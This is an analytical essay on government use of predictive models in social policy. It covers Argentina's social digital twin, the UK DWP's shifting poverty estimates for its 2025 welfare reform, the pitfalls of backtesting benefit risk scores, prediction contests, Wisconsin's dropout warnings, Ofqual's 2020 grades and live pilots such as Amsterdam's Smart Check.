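On 2 August, *Gemelo Social Digital* (Celichini, 2026), an article in the newspaper La Nación, reported an admission from within the ministry that "no hay nada" ("there is nothing"). According to AIthropology Lab, the government acknowledged that the twin was not even at the design stage. On 28 August, more than 30 people spoke at a Chamber hearing on Thiel and Palantir that lasted over five hours. Deputies had invited government officials, who did not attend.

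If the admission is right, the ministry had not linked anyone's records for the twin, but it does link them for other purposes. *Argentina Rolls Out SISOC to Centralize and Oversee Social Benefits*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, describes a ministry system with about 7.2 million individual profiles. The system checks these profiles against tax and social security records and flags irregularities. Officials say this has led them to remove benefit recipients who owned several homes or cars. SISOC is used to run benefits rather than simulate reforms, but it suggests that a ministry can build detailed personal files well before it has a model that predicts anything.

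In September, Murano reported in *Con la economía estallada, el gobierno acelera el ciberespionaje* (2026) that the government had authorised AI for crime prevention, a different use from the one announced in May. A bill before Congress, *Creación del Sistema Nacional de Gemelos Digitales* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2026), would create a national system of digital twins for planning. It defines them broadly enough to include models of "complex phenomena" as well as infrastructure and territory.

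### Benefits without a system to examine

When Milei announced the twin, neither outsiders nor the ministry could test it, because there was no model to run on a past year, no assumption to vary and no forecast to compare with a trial. By its own plan, the ministry still had to find out which databases existed, so it did not yet know whether it could join them or whether the result would predict how families respond to a policy. The ministry acknowledged that the project was preliminary, but the launch presented the twin as a change of paradigm, and in July iProfesional still described it as a system the government had launched.

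Critics also had no design to examine. They could ask about surveillance or Palantir, but they could not check whether the system involved either, or whether the ministry's assurance about anonymity was true.

Madrid's city council took a more useful first step by publishing *Estrategia Gemelo Digital Ayuntamiento Madrid*, a framework document that covers its twin's scope, demonstration projects, architecture, phases and milestones. Madrid has an easier task because it is modelling buildings, which, unlike people, have no privacy to protect and do not respond to changes in the rules. The document does not show that the twin will work, but residents can compare it with what the council delivers. A ministry planning a social twin could also run a small test before promising anything larger, by having the model predict the measured effect of one past reform, as Todd and Wolpin did for PROGRESA,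 and publishing how close the prediction came.

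## How a scenario enters a political decision

Argentina's deputies had no forecast to question, while British MPs had three in less than four months for a single bill cutting disability and sickness benefits, all from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). DWP first estimated that the reform would increase the number of people in poverty in 2029–30 by 250,000, then by 150,000, and finally that it would reduce the number by 50,000. The estimates changed mainly because the government changed the bill, but critics also disputed DWP's baseline.

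### The estimate of March 2025

The government set out the reform on 18 March 2025 and included it in the Spring Statement, an update on the public finances, on 26 March. One of its two main cuts was to PIP, the disability benefit whose cost earlier forecasts had underestimated. The Resolution Foundation's *No workaround* explains that claimants get points under ten headings for difficulty with daily living, and that eight points in total were enough for the standard payment. The new rule also required at least four points under a single heading, so someone with two points under each of four headings would no longer qualify.

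The other cut was to the health element of Universal Credit, which was worth £97 a week. New claimants from April 2026 would get £50, and existing claimants would have their payment frozen. In return, the basic rate of Universal Credit would rise faster than inflation, and the government would spend £1 billion a year by 2029–30 on helping disabled people into work.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) put the saving at £4.8 billion a year by 2029–30 in its impact assessment, *Spring Statement 2025 health and disability benefit reforms* (2025). It estimated that 3.2 million families would lose an average of £1,720 a year and 3.8 million would gain an average of £420. Using its Policy Simulation Model, DWP also estimated that 250,000 more people, including 50,000 children, would be in relative poverty after housing costs. Many of the losers were "notional" future recipients, DWP's term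 for people who were not yet claiming but would have qualified by 2029–30 under the old rules.

### Two more estimates in eight days

The government introduced the bill on 18 June, according to UK Parliament's *Universal Credit Act 2025* (2025). More than 120 Labour MPs soon signed an amendment to block it, and on 27 June ministers offered concessions. The new PIP rule would apply only to new claims, and existing recipients of the health element would have their Universal Credit income protected against inflation. On 30 June, the day before the Commons was due to vote on the bill in principle, DWP published its second estimate. Stephen Timms, the minister for disability, drew attention to it the same day in a letter to all MPs, *Welfare Reform* (Timms, 2025).

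This estimate was out of date before the next day's debate ended. On 1 July, Timms confirmed that the government would remove the PIP rule from the bill (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit and Personal Independence Payment Bill Debate*, 2025). MPs then had to vote with no official poverty estimate for the policy that remained. They rejected an amendment to stop the bill by 328 votes to 150 (TheyWorkForYou, *Universal Credit and Personal Independent Payment Bill*, 2025).

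DWP published its third estimate on 7 July. Two days later the Commons passed the bill by 336 votes to 242, as Centre for Care's *Pathways to Work* (2025) reports, and it became law on 3 September. The table gives all three estimates of the change in the number of people in poverty in Great Britain in 2029–30, on DWP's four measures of poverty. Figures are rounded to the nearest 50,000.

| Published | Who the PIP rule would affect | Relative, after housing costs | Relative, before housing costs | Absolute, after housing costs | Absolute, before housing costs |
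|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 26 March | New and existing claimants | +250,000 | +100,000 | +200,000 | +100,000 |
| 30 June | New claimants only | +150,000 | 0 | +100,000 | +50,000 |
| 7 July | Nobody | −50,000 | −150,000 | −100,000 | −100,000 |

Ministers, MPs and journalists nearly always used the first column of figures. On 30 June they could have said, just as accurately, that the effect on relative poverty before housing costs rounded to zero. The Spectator's *Will the welfare bill really push 150,000 into poverty?* (2025) attacked the choice of relative poverty and called the numbers "completely meaningless". But DWP's figures for absolute poverty after housing costs also showed a rise in both March and June, so the choice of relative poverty alone doesn't explain the rise.

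### The dispute over the baseline

In November 2023 the previous government announced a plan to tighten the Work Capability Assessment, the test that decides who gets the health element. The Department for Work and Pensions' equality analysis of the 2025 reforms notes that the High Court declared the consultation on the plan unlawful in January 2025, and that the new government dropped the plan before it took effect. Yet DWP's baseline for 2029–30 assumed that the plan would go ahead, so cancelling it counted as a reduction in poverty, which DWP put at 150,000 people.

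To see the effect of this choice, suppose 10 million people would be in poverty in 2029–30 under the rules in force in March 2025. That figure is invented, but the differences in the table come from DWP's estimates.

| Scenario for 2029–30 | People in poverty |
|---|---:|
| Rules in force in March 2025 | 10,000,000 |
| Those rules plus the earlier planned cut (DWP's baseline) | 10,150,000 |
| The March 2025 package, with the earlier cut cancelled | 10,400,000 |

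The package adds 250,000 people when measured from DWP's baseline (10,400,000 − 10,150,000) and 400,000 when measured from the rules people were living under (10,400,000 − 10,000,000). Both calculations use the same simulated population after the reform.

The Canary quotes Iain Porter of the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, who put the increase at "closer to 400,000" on the day of the Spring Statement and accused DWP of sleight of hand. The New Economics Foundation, a think tank, reached about 340,000 by a different method in *The true scale and impact of benefit cuts for ill and disabled people* (2025). It combined DWP's estimates that the PIP rule alone would put 300,000 people in poverty and the changes to benefit rates 50,000, with an allowance for people affected by both.

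Combining separate results is risky because a family may stay above the poverty line after either loss alone but fall below it after both. Adding back the 150,000 avoids this problem if DWP calculated the gain from cancelling the earlier cut at the old benefit rates, as its description suggests. Because DWP rounded both numbers, the answer could still be between 350,000 and 450,000.

The same adjustment turns the June estimate into a rise of 300,000. It also changes the July estimate from a fall of 50,000 to a rise of 100,000, the figure in Benefits and Work's *Labour's poverty lie*. The House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee warned of a smaller rise and, according to Big Issue's *Universal credit cuts will push 50,000 into poverty despite government's U-turn*, wanted the government to delay the cuts to the health element until it understood their full impact.

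DWP based its choice on how the government budgets. Official forecasts include policies that ministers have announced but not yet carried out, and new measures count as changes from those forecasts. The Office for Budget Responsibility confirms in *Economic effects of policy changes* that it had already adjusted its forecast for the earlier plan. The Treasury was counting on the savings, so cancelling the plan had a cost to the public finances, which the New Economics Foundation puts at £1.6 billion. The Resolution Foundation accepted that this was correct "in strict scorecard terms", but pointed out that households would never feel the cancellation as a gain.

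The convention makes sense for a budget but not for telling people how a reform will change their lives. DWP's description made the problem worse, because it said the baseline "assumes existing benefit rules", and the earlier cut was never an existing rule. DWP said it kept the baseline for the later estimates to be consistent with its previous analysis. That did make the three estimates easier to compare, but DWP could have published a second set of results alongside them.

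A parliamentary question of 14 May, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment and Universal Credit* (2025), asked for estimates with and without the earlier cut in the baseline. Six days later the employment minister, Alison McGovern, replied by referring to the published assessment and its separate tables for each measure. But DWP had warned in that assessment against using those tables to work out the overall impact.

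### Caveats that came and went

DWP rounded its results because of "uncertainties inherent in the modelling approach", but it did not publish a range for any of them. The June figure was especially uncertain. The original PIP rule depended on how claimants had scored their points, and the concession depended on whether they were new or existing claimants, but DWP's model contained neither piece of information. Its analysts had to make assumptions about which simulated people would lose money, and they published what they called a central estimate. Readers could not tell how much the result would have changed under other reasonable assumptions.

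Ministers mentioned the uncertainty more when the figures were unwelcome. *Welfare cuts will push 250,000 people into poverty, DWP impact assessment finds* (Scotson, 2025) reports that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, rejected her own government's finding in March. On 30 June a spokesman for the prime minister described the modelling as "subject to uncertainty", according to MoneyAM. Nine days later, when the estimate had changed to a fall in poverty, Timms told the Commons that the assessment "makes it clear that 50,000 children will be lifted out of poverty", as Parallel Parliament records. Both estimates came from the same model, and 50,000 is the smallest change that DWP's rounding can show. On 22 July a minister in the House of Lords was more careful, calling the figure an estimate and adding that it left out the effects of employment support, according to Westminster Brief's *Universal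 Credit Bill*.

The government answered the poverty figures mainly by pointing to those effects and to any extra work that people did because of the cuts. DWP's static model could not estimate these, and neither could the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in March. The OBR says in *The potential impacts of welfare reforms that have not been incorporated* that the government had not supplied a comprehensive and robust analysis, and that there was too little time to produce one. The only employment effect it included was a loss of 16,000 jobs from cancelling the earlier cut.

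Before the vote, the Resolution Foundation made its own estimate of how many people the reform would bring into work. It identified the people in the household survey who would be affected, calculated how much the reform would change their incomes or their gain from working, and applied earlier research on how strongly people respond to such changes. It estimated that the benefit cuts would bring 38,000 to 57,000 people into work, and the employment support another 23,000 to 48,000. Even if each of the 105,000 jobs in the highest estimate had kept one person out of poverty, the March figure would have fallen only from 250,000 to 145,000. If the jobs had been spread evenly among the people losing money, the reduction would have been about 7,000, too small to change DWP's rounded figure.

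The Resolution Foundation stressed that its estimates were very uncertain, and it did not include possible effects of stricter requirements to prepare for work. The estimates still give good reason to doubt Reeves's statement that she was "absolutely certain" the reforms would get people into work "instead of pushing people into poverty".

Opponents also misread the omission of employment effects from DWP's poverty analysis. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, told the Commons that the government's impact assessments showed the bill would get nobody into work, as if DWP had estimated the effect to be zero.

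Figures for 2029–30 are also a poor guide to the reform's eventual effect, because that year falls early in the move from the old rate to the new one. In DWP's March projections, the number of people on the new, lower health element grew from 120,000 in 2026–27 to 730,000 in 2029–30, while the number on the old rate fell. This replacement would continue after 2030. A count of people in poverty also does not measure the further losses of the 700,000 families who, on the government's figures, were already below the line.

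### What MPs did with the number

Despite these faults, the published estimate let MPs challenge the government with its own evidence, which ministers could not dismiss as a campaign group's invention. The first amendment to block the bill, reproduced in LabourList's *Welfare reform bill*, cited the 250,000 people and 50,000 children among its reasons. Another was that the OBR would not publish its analysis of employment until the autumn. Nobody can show that the estimate caused the concessions, since MPs had many other objections, including the lack of a formal consultation with disabled people.

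In the Commons debate on 1 July (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*, 2025), an opposition MP asked Liz Kendall, the work and pensions secretary, why her own figures showed another 150,000 people in poverty. She answered by attacking the Conservatives' record and citing free school meals, which she said would take 100,000 children out of poverty. A Labour supporter of the concessions then asked for further assessments that accounted for employment support. Kendall promised updated assessments before the bill's next stage. DWP published the new poverty estimate in time, but it still left out employment.

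Rachael Maskell, the Labour MP who moved the second amendment, spoke of 430,000 people on PIP losing £4,500. In DWP's assessment, however, these were future recipients, and most people listening would have had no way of knowing that.

### Who could have run it again

DWP produced its second estimate three days, including a weekend, after the government announced the concessions, and its third six days after ministers dropped the PIP rule. Its analysts may have started earlier, but they could test a changed policy within about a week. MPs could not make them do so. Neil Duncan-Jordan, a Labour MP, submitted a written question on 27 June asking for an updated poverty assessment, and the answer came on 4 July, three days after the vote, as UK Parliament's *Universal Credit and Personal Independence Payment Bill* (2025) shows.

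Outside organisations estimated the cost sooner. On 27 June, the day of the concessions, the Resolution Foundation's *Welfare concessions will prevent current claimants from suffering income losses* (2025) estimated that they would cost £2.6 billion to £3.2 billion in 2029–30. The Institute for Fiscal Studies calculated £3.0 billion. Part of the cost can be worked out by multiplication alone, since 370,000 existing PIP claimants each keeping about £4,150 a year comes to roughly £1.5 billion.

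A poverty estimate is harder because it depends on the rest of each household's income. Outsiders could have simulated the changes to Universal Credit on an open model such as UKMOD or PolicyEngine. For the PIP rule, they would have had to assume which people in the survey scored fewer than four points under every heading. They could also have added the 150,000 back to DWP's result, as critics did, but only DWP could run its model on the other baseline.

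## What a test on past records shows about a risk score

Nobody can check DWP's March 2025 estimate against real poverty figures, but risk scores look much easier to check. A department has records of many thousands of past claims and knows, or thinks it knows, which were wrong, so it can test a model on them.

### Running a backtest

Suppose a department wants a model that selects benefit claims for review. It has to choose an outcome in its records for the model to predict, such as a caseworker later correcting the award. Analysts then split the past claims into two sets. They train the model on one set, which means software adjusts a formula until high scores go mostly to claims that turned out to be wrong. They keep the other set for testing, because a model can fit its training records closely by picking up coincidences that won't recur. Ideally the test claims are more recent than the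 training claims, since a live model scores claims made after its training data.

The model gives each test claim a score, and officials choose a threshold above which a claim goes for review. A lower threshold flags more incorrect claims but also more correct ones. This invented test has 10,000 claims, of which 2 per cent are incorrect. The model flags 70 per cent of the incorrect claims and 10 per cent of the correct ones.

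| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Incorrect claims | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Correct claims | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,120 | 8,880 | 10,000 |

Analysts summarise such a table with three measures:

- Sensitivity is the share of incorrect claims that the model flags, here 140 ÷ 200, or 70 per cent.
- Specificity is the share of correct claims that it leaves alone, here 8,820 ÷ 9,800, or 90 per cent.
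- Precision is the share of flagged claims that are incorrect, here 140 ÷ 1,120, or 12.5 per cent.

Seven out of eight flagged claims are therefore correct. Precision is this low because there are 49 correct claims for every incorrect one, so a modest error rate among the correct claims produces a lot of false alarms. If r is the share of all claims that are incorrect, then

Precision = (sensitivity × r) ÷ [sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)]

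With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would rise to 44 per cent if a tenth of all claims were wrong.

Whether 12.5 per cent is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged claim. Random checks would find an incorrect claim 2 per cent of the time, so checks on flagged claims find them about six times as often. That may be worthwhile if a check takes a caseworker five minutes with a document. But if the department stops each flagged payment until the claimant proves their case, 980 people with correct claims lose income so that it can catch 140 incorrect ones. Overall accuracy does not capture this trade-off. The model is right about 89.6 per cent of claims, while a rule that flagged nobody would be right about 98 per cent.

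Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect claim scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUC doesn't reflect how rare incorrect claims are, so a model can have a high AUC but low precision.

### Why a good result can mislead

The most serious problem for benefit models is that a department knows the true outcome only for claims that someone chose to investigate. Suppose again that 200 of 10,000 claims are wrong, and that errors are equally common among the 1,000 self-employed claimants and the other 9,000. Caseworkers have investigated only the self-employed and found 20 incorrect claims, so the records count the other 180 incorrect claims as correct. A model that flags everyone who is self-employed would catch every recorded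 error, and in a backtest it would look ten times as good as random selection. It would actually catch only a tenth of all errors, which is no better than random selection.

Keeping some records aside for testing does not help, because the same errors are missing from both sets. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the "selective labels problem" in a 2017 paper cited in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024). It affects other fields too. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that a lender has repayment data only for people it lent to. One remedy is to investigate a random sample of claims, as DWP does with Universal Credit advances.

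Even a complete set of outcomes may not record what officials care about. US courts use risk scores to help decide whom to detain before trial, and developers train the scoring models on arrests because nobody can observe all crime. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, the same behaviour leads to more arrests there, and a model can predict arrests well while exaggerating the risk that Black defendants pose. In a benefit system, a corrected award might reflect fraud, an honest mistake or the department's own error. A model that predicts corrections may mostly flag people with complicated circumstances, even if ministers describe it as a tool against fraud.

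Conditions also change between the test and live use. The Public Safety Assessment, a pre-trial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from about 300 US jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places using it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its data, so courts there detain too many people. In the benefit example, precision would drop from 12.5 to 1.4 per cent if only 0.2 per cent of claims were wrong. The health technology company Epic advertised an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In 2021, after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool, researchers measured an AUC of 0.63.

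An accurate prediction does not show that acting on it will help. Tutoring won't keep a pupil who is very likely to leave a school because the family is moving to another city, but it might greatly help a pupil at lower risk. Past outcomes also reflect what people did about earlier risks. One hospital model rated patients with asthma as less likely than others to need readmission because doctors had routinely sent them to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to give them less care would have put them in danger.

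### The Fragile Families Challenge and its successors

Some outcomes may be hard to predict however good the data are. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of a 2017 test of this. The researchers used data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed children born in large US cities around 2000. They provided 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and invited others to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, and whether the family had been evicted, suffered material hardship, or had a main carer who was laid off or took job training.

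Participants could see the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. The organisers used part of the other half for a public leaderboard and kept the rest secret until the end. They scored each entry by

R² = 1 − Σᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ÷ Σᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the real outcome for family i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average in the training data. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time.

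The 160 teams that submitted valid entries did badly. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the best R² scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error shrinks by only about 11 per cent, rather than 20, because the formula squares the errors. The best entries were only slightly better than a model with four variables: the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. Many entries did worse than this model.

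The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Nearly every team predicted the ordinary cases well but missed the unusual ones that a welfare agency would most want to find, such as families who were evicted.

The contest was somewhat easier than a real forecast, because participants had age-15 results for other families. But the sample was small compared with government records, and machine learning has improved a lot since 2017. A Dutch contest called PreFer dealt with both points. According to PreFer's *The task, goal, and research questions*, entrants used data up to 2020 to predict which people aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the following three years. One part used population registers, with records on 4 million people for training and another million for the final test.

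*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) reports the best result on the registers as an F1 score of 0.59. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

A perfect model would score 1. A basic demographic model scored 0.19, so the extra data helped. The winning model used decision trees, an established method, and scored slightly higher than a fine-tuned language model and a transformer trained on people's life histories, which both scored 0.57. In the part of the contest that used survey data, accuracy fell substantially when researchers removed people's statements about whether they intended to have children, information that government registers do not contain.

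In *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, their summary of the contest, Sivak and Stulp (2026) conclude that small samples are unlikely to be the main reason for the models' modest accuracy. Chance in conception and pregnancy limits how well anyone could predict births, but even the best models fell short of that limit. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) found the same weakness in many outcomes besides births, after training thousands of models for each.

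These results apply more directly to a score that predicts whether a child will be in hardship in six years than to one that flags incorrect benefit claims. The child's hardship depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, but a claim is already correct or incorrect when the model scores it, so better data could in principle show which. For a claims model, missing and misleading outcome data are probably a bigger obstacle than unpredictable events.

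### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

The outcome was more predictable for Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System. From 2012 the state's education department used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, family income and school size, to estimate the chance that they would finish high school on time. It labelled about 11 per cent of pupils high-risk and advised schools to help them first.

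Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the predictions with what happened to about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97 per cent of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, against 83 per cent of the moderate-risk group and just over two-thirds of the high-risk group. The AUC was 0.80, lower than the developers' original estimate of 0.86 but still good. Even so, most high-risk pupils graduated on time. Some of them may have done so because the warning brought them help, in which case a simple count of errors would include the system's successes.

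The scores also ranked some groups unfairly. Among pupils with an actual 80 per cent chance of graduating, the system estimated that chance at about 35 per cent for White pupils and about 60 per cent for other pupils. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore have put White pupils ahead of others at equal risk.

To find out whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just either side of the cut-off between labels. Pupils whose estimated chance of graduating was just below the cut-off, at about 75.5 per cent, were labelled high-risk, and those just above it were labelled moderate-risk. The two groups were nearly identical apart from the label, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates would probably be an effect of the label. The study estimated that a high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points.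 The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6, so the system may have helped considerably or not at all.

A randomised trial of similar systems in 73 schools in the US Midwest found a small fall in chronic absence after a year but no effect on suspensions or low grades. Wisconsin would have struggled to learn more from its own records. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state did not tell schools what to do with the scores and did not systematically record what help pupils received. Wisconsin's system ended in 2023.

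The researchers then tested whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on data about schools and districts, and tested both on about 40,000 pupils. Of the 11 per cent of pupils rated most at risk by the first model, 61 per cent graduated on time. The figure for the second model was 68 per cent. If help raised each pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it would produce the same number of extra graduates in either group. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting whole schools was also a "much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes", since a state can give a school money or smaller classes.

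The calculation assumes that help works equally well for both groups, which nobody has shown. Targeting schools would also miss struggling pupils in successful schools. But the finding is a problem for any agency that collects detailed personal data to improve its targeting, because the individual model's extra accuracy may have had no practical benefit in Wisconsin.

### England's exam grades in 2020

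Schools in Wisconsin could ignore a score, but in England in 2020 a statistical model was meant to determine the grades that students would take to universities and employers. The government had cancelled the summer exams because of COVID-19, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers for the grade each student would probably have achieved and for a ranking of the students in each subject.

Ofqual worried, with some reason, that teachers would grade generously. On teachers' grades alone, the share of A-level entries with the top grade, A*, would have risen from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in a year. Ofqual therefore chose a model based on each school's past results in the subject, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. Suppose a school's past results pointed to 10 per cent A*, 20 per cent A, 30 per cent B and 40 per cent C. In a class of 20, the two students teachers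 ranked highest would get an A*, the next four an A, the next six a B and the last eight a C.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how the regulator selected this model. Ofqual tested 11 options by using data from earlier years to predict 2019 grades, then comparing the predictions with the real grades. It excluded the 2019 results from the schools' past performance. But teachers had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks, which gave the model part of the answer it was supposed to predict.

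Suppose the teacher ranks a student seventh in the class of 20 when the student would have come second in the exam. The student gets a B instead of an A*, and two others move up a grade. The school still has exactly the predicted number of each grade, so a check on totals would not reveal the mistake. The 2019 test could not contain such a mistake, because its rankings were correct by construction. When Ofqual described the method, it mentioned only one limitation of the substitute rankings, that students with equal marks would tie. It did acknowledge in its summary that the accuracy figures assumed "that the rank orders submitted by centres are correct".

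In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, Ofqual's model placed more than 90 per cent of students within one grade of their real result. This analysis left out schools with fewer than ten students in a subject. It also counted a student with a B as accurately graded if the real result was an A, a difference that can lose someone a university place. Ofqual pointed out that exam marking is inconsistent too, and considered the model's accuracy broadly comparable. But the comparison depends on teachers ranking their students perfectly. Ofqual cited research showing that teachers rank students better than they predict grades, which is a reason to prefer rankings but doesn't show how many students they would misplace.

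The live system also differed from the test by giving more weight to teachers' grades for small classes, a step the simulations had left out. Ofqual rejected models that relied more heavily on those grades partly because it had no past data to validate them. It also had no past data to validate the rankings in the model it chose.

Ofqual published the model on 13 August. It later abandoned the plan to use the calculated grades alone, and its *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. Nobody can measure how accurate the model was in 2020, because the students never sat the exams.

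### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues argue that failures like these are built into a whole class of systems, which they call predictive optimisation. Predictive optimisation means using machine learning to predict a future outcome for a person, then making a decision about them based on the prediction. The researchers found 47 likely examples in 387 news reports, papers and other sources, and studied eight with serious consequences, including tools for pre-trial detention, child protection, hiring and predicting school dropout.

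They raise seven objections. Five concern problems already described: unsuitable outcomes, changed conditions, the limits of prediction, predictions that don't lead to good decisions, and unequal performance between groups. They add that no technical repair can fully remove this inequality. If incorrect claims are more common in one group than another, an imperfect score that means the same thing for both will flag a larger share of the correct claims in one of them. The other two objections are that people learn to game the inputs, and that a proper system for explaining and reviewing decisions would use up much of the money that automation was supposed to save.

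Wang and colleagues found at least some evidence of all seven problems in each of the eight systems. They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify a system before using it, rather than critics having to prove that it does harm. They offer 27 questions for developers to answer. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they put the point less strongly, saying that the problems cause predictive optimisation to "fail on its own terms".

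Some of the evidence is weak. All seven findings about a life insurance tool rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which can include an analysis of a similar product. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps largely to companies' secrecy, which supports their demand that developers produce the evidence.

Researchers also disagree about how often a prediction is enough. Wang and colleagues quote Kleinberg and colleagues, who compare some policy problems to deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking one doesn't affect the weather, so a good forecast is all you need. Wang and colleagues say they have found no real policy problem like this. Reviewing a benefit claim comes fairly close, because the review doesn't change whether the claim was correct. A model used to find errors in current claims falls outside Wang and colleagues' strict definition, which requires a future outcome, but the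 objections about selected records, poor stand-ins and changing conditions still apply to it.

### Comparing the model with people

The main reply is that someone has to choose which claims to review, and people choose badly too. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement can be inconsistent, biased and expensive. Psychologists have compared it with statistical formulas since Paul Meehl's work in 1954, and *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) revisits that debate. Conversable Economist's *The benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's summary that in the median study, formulas are right 73 per cent of the time and clinicians 68 per cent. At those rates, a formula would still get 270 of 1,000 cases wrong, 50 fewer than clinicians would.

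Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this the "Awful Human Argument" and think it far too optimistic about decisions that concern people. They equally doubt that combining people with machines will solve the problem. Evidence from a field experiment in university admissions is mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) found that admissions staff's decisions did not systematically depend on which of two models' scores they saw. This suggests the staff weren't simply following the score, but doesn't show that they were catching its mistakes.

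A model's error rate means little without a comparison, and the model may not do better than the alternative. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts. In the same test, a formula with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS did with 137. Salganik and colleagues therefore advise governments to compare a complex model with both a simple one and human experts before using it.

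A backtest cannot fairly compare a model's selection of benefit claims for investigation with caseworkers' selection. The department knows the outcomes of the claims that caseworkers chose to investigate, but not of those that only the model would have chosen. For a fair comparison, it has to send claims selected by the model, by caseworkers and at random to reviewers who do not know how each claim was selected. This requires working on live cases, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model and DWP does with advances.

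## What live pilots reveal before and after full use

Testing a risk score fairly against caseworkers requires live cases, so a bad model can delay someone's money before officials discover that it is bad. Officials can limit the harm by moving in steps from tests on old records to full use. In a silent run, the software scores new claims but nobody acts on the scores. In a live pilot, caseworkers act on some of the scores, and officials compare the results with those from another way of choosing claims. A staged rollout then extends the system to more offices or more claims, and monitoring continues as long as the system is in use.

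### From a silent run to routine use

The hypothetical model in the backtest flagged 1,120 of 10,000 claims. If it flags 2,000 of the next 10,000 in a silent run, either the claims have changed or something is wrong with the data, and officials find out before anyone loses a payment. They can also see whether the model flags one group far more often than another. But they can't measure its precision, because the only flagged claims that get investigated are those caseworkers pick for their own reasons.

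A live pilot can measure precision if it is large enough. For a comparison between two ways of choosing claims, the number needed from each is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of chosen claims that turn out to be incorrect. The 7.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If 12.5 per cent of the model's choices are incorrect and 2 per cent of random ones are, about 100 claims from each source will do. If caseworkers' choices are incorrect 10 per cent of the time, the pilot needs about 2,500 from each. A small pilot can therefore show that a model beats chance and still leave open whether it beats the staff.

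A pilot also needs many claims to check for unfairness. If the model wrongly flags 12 per cent of correct claims from women and 8 per cent of those from men, the pilot needs about 880 correct claims from each sex to detect the gap. Reviewers also have to check some claims that the model did not flag, to find out which of those were correct.

Before they see any results, officials should write down what would make them stop the pilot. A team that has spent two years on a model can usually find a reason to extend a disappointing pilot. Repeated testing also makes false findings more likely. If the model and the caseworkers are equally good, a single test has a 5 per cent chance of showing a difference that isn't there, but five tests during the pilot raise that chance to about 14 per cent. The team should still be free to act on evidence of harm at any time.

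| Stage | What officials measure | Reason to stop | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Share of claims flagged, missing data, gaps between groups | Results far from the backtest | The official who approves the project |
| Live pilot | Errors found, false alarms and delays, against caseworkers and random selection | No gain over caseworkers, or more harm to one group | The same official, or the politician in charge |
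| Staged rollout | Backlogs and appeals, against offices still using the old method | The pilot's gains disappear | Senior official for spending, or minister |
| Monitoring | Errors in a continuing random sample, successful appeals | Performance below a level set in advance | The system's owner, or sometimes a regulator or court |

A rollout can reveal problems that a pilot is too small to cause. An office may have time for ten extra reviews a week, while 500 would create a queue. If officials choose at random which offices go first, they can compare those offices with the rest. They also need to keep the old method working, because an office that has already reassigned its investigators can't easily go back.

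Monitoring needs a random sample for the same reason a backtest does, and retraining a model on claims it selected itself can worsen its blind spots.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a model called Smart Check in a live pilot and then abandoned it. *Researchworthiness*, the tool's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, describes it as an aid for staff deciding whether a welfare application needs investigation. Smart Check scored applicants, not existing recipients, so a false alarm could lead to an investigation while the applicant had little or no income.

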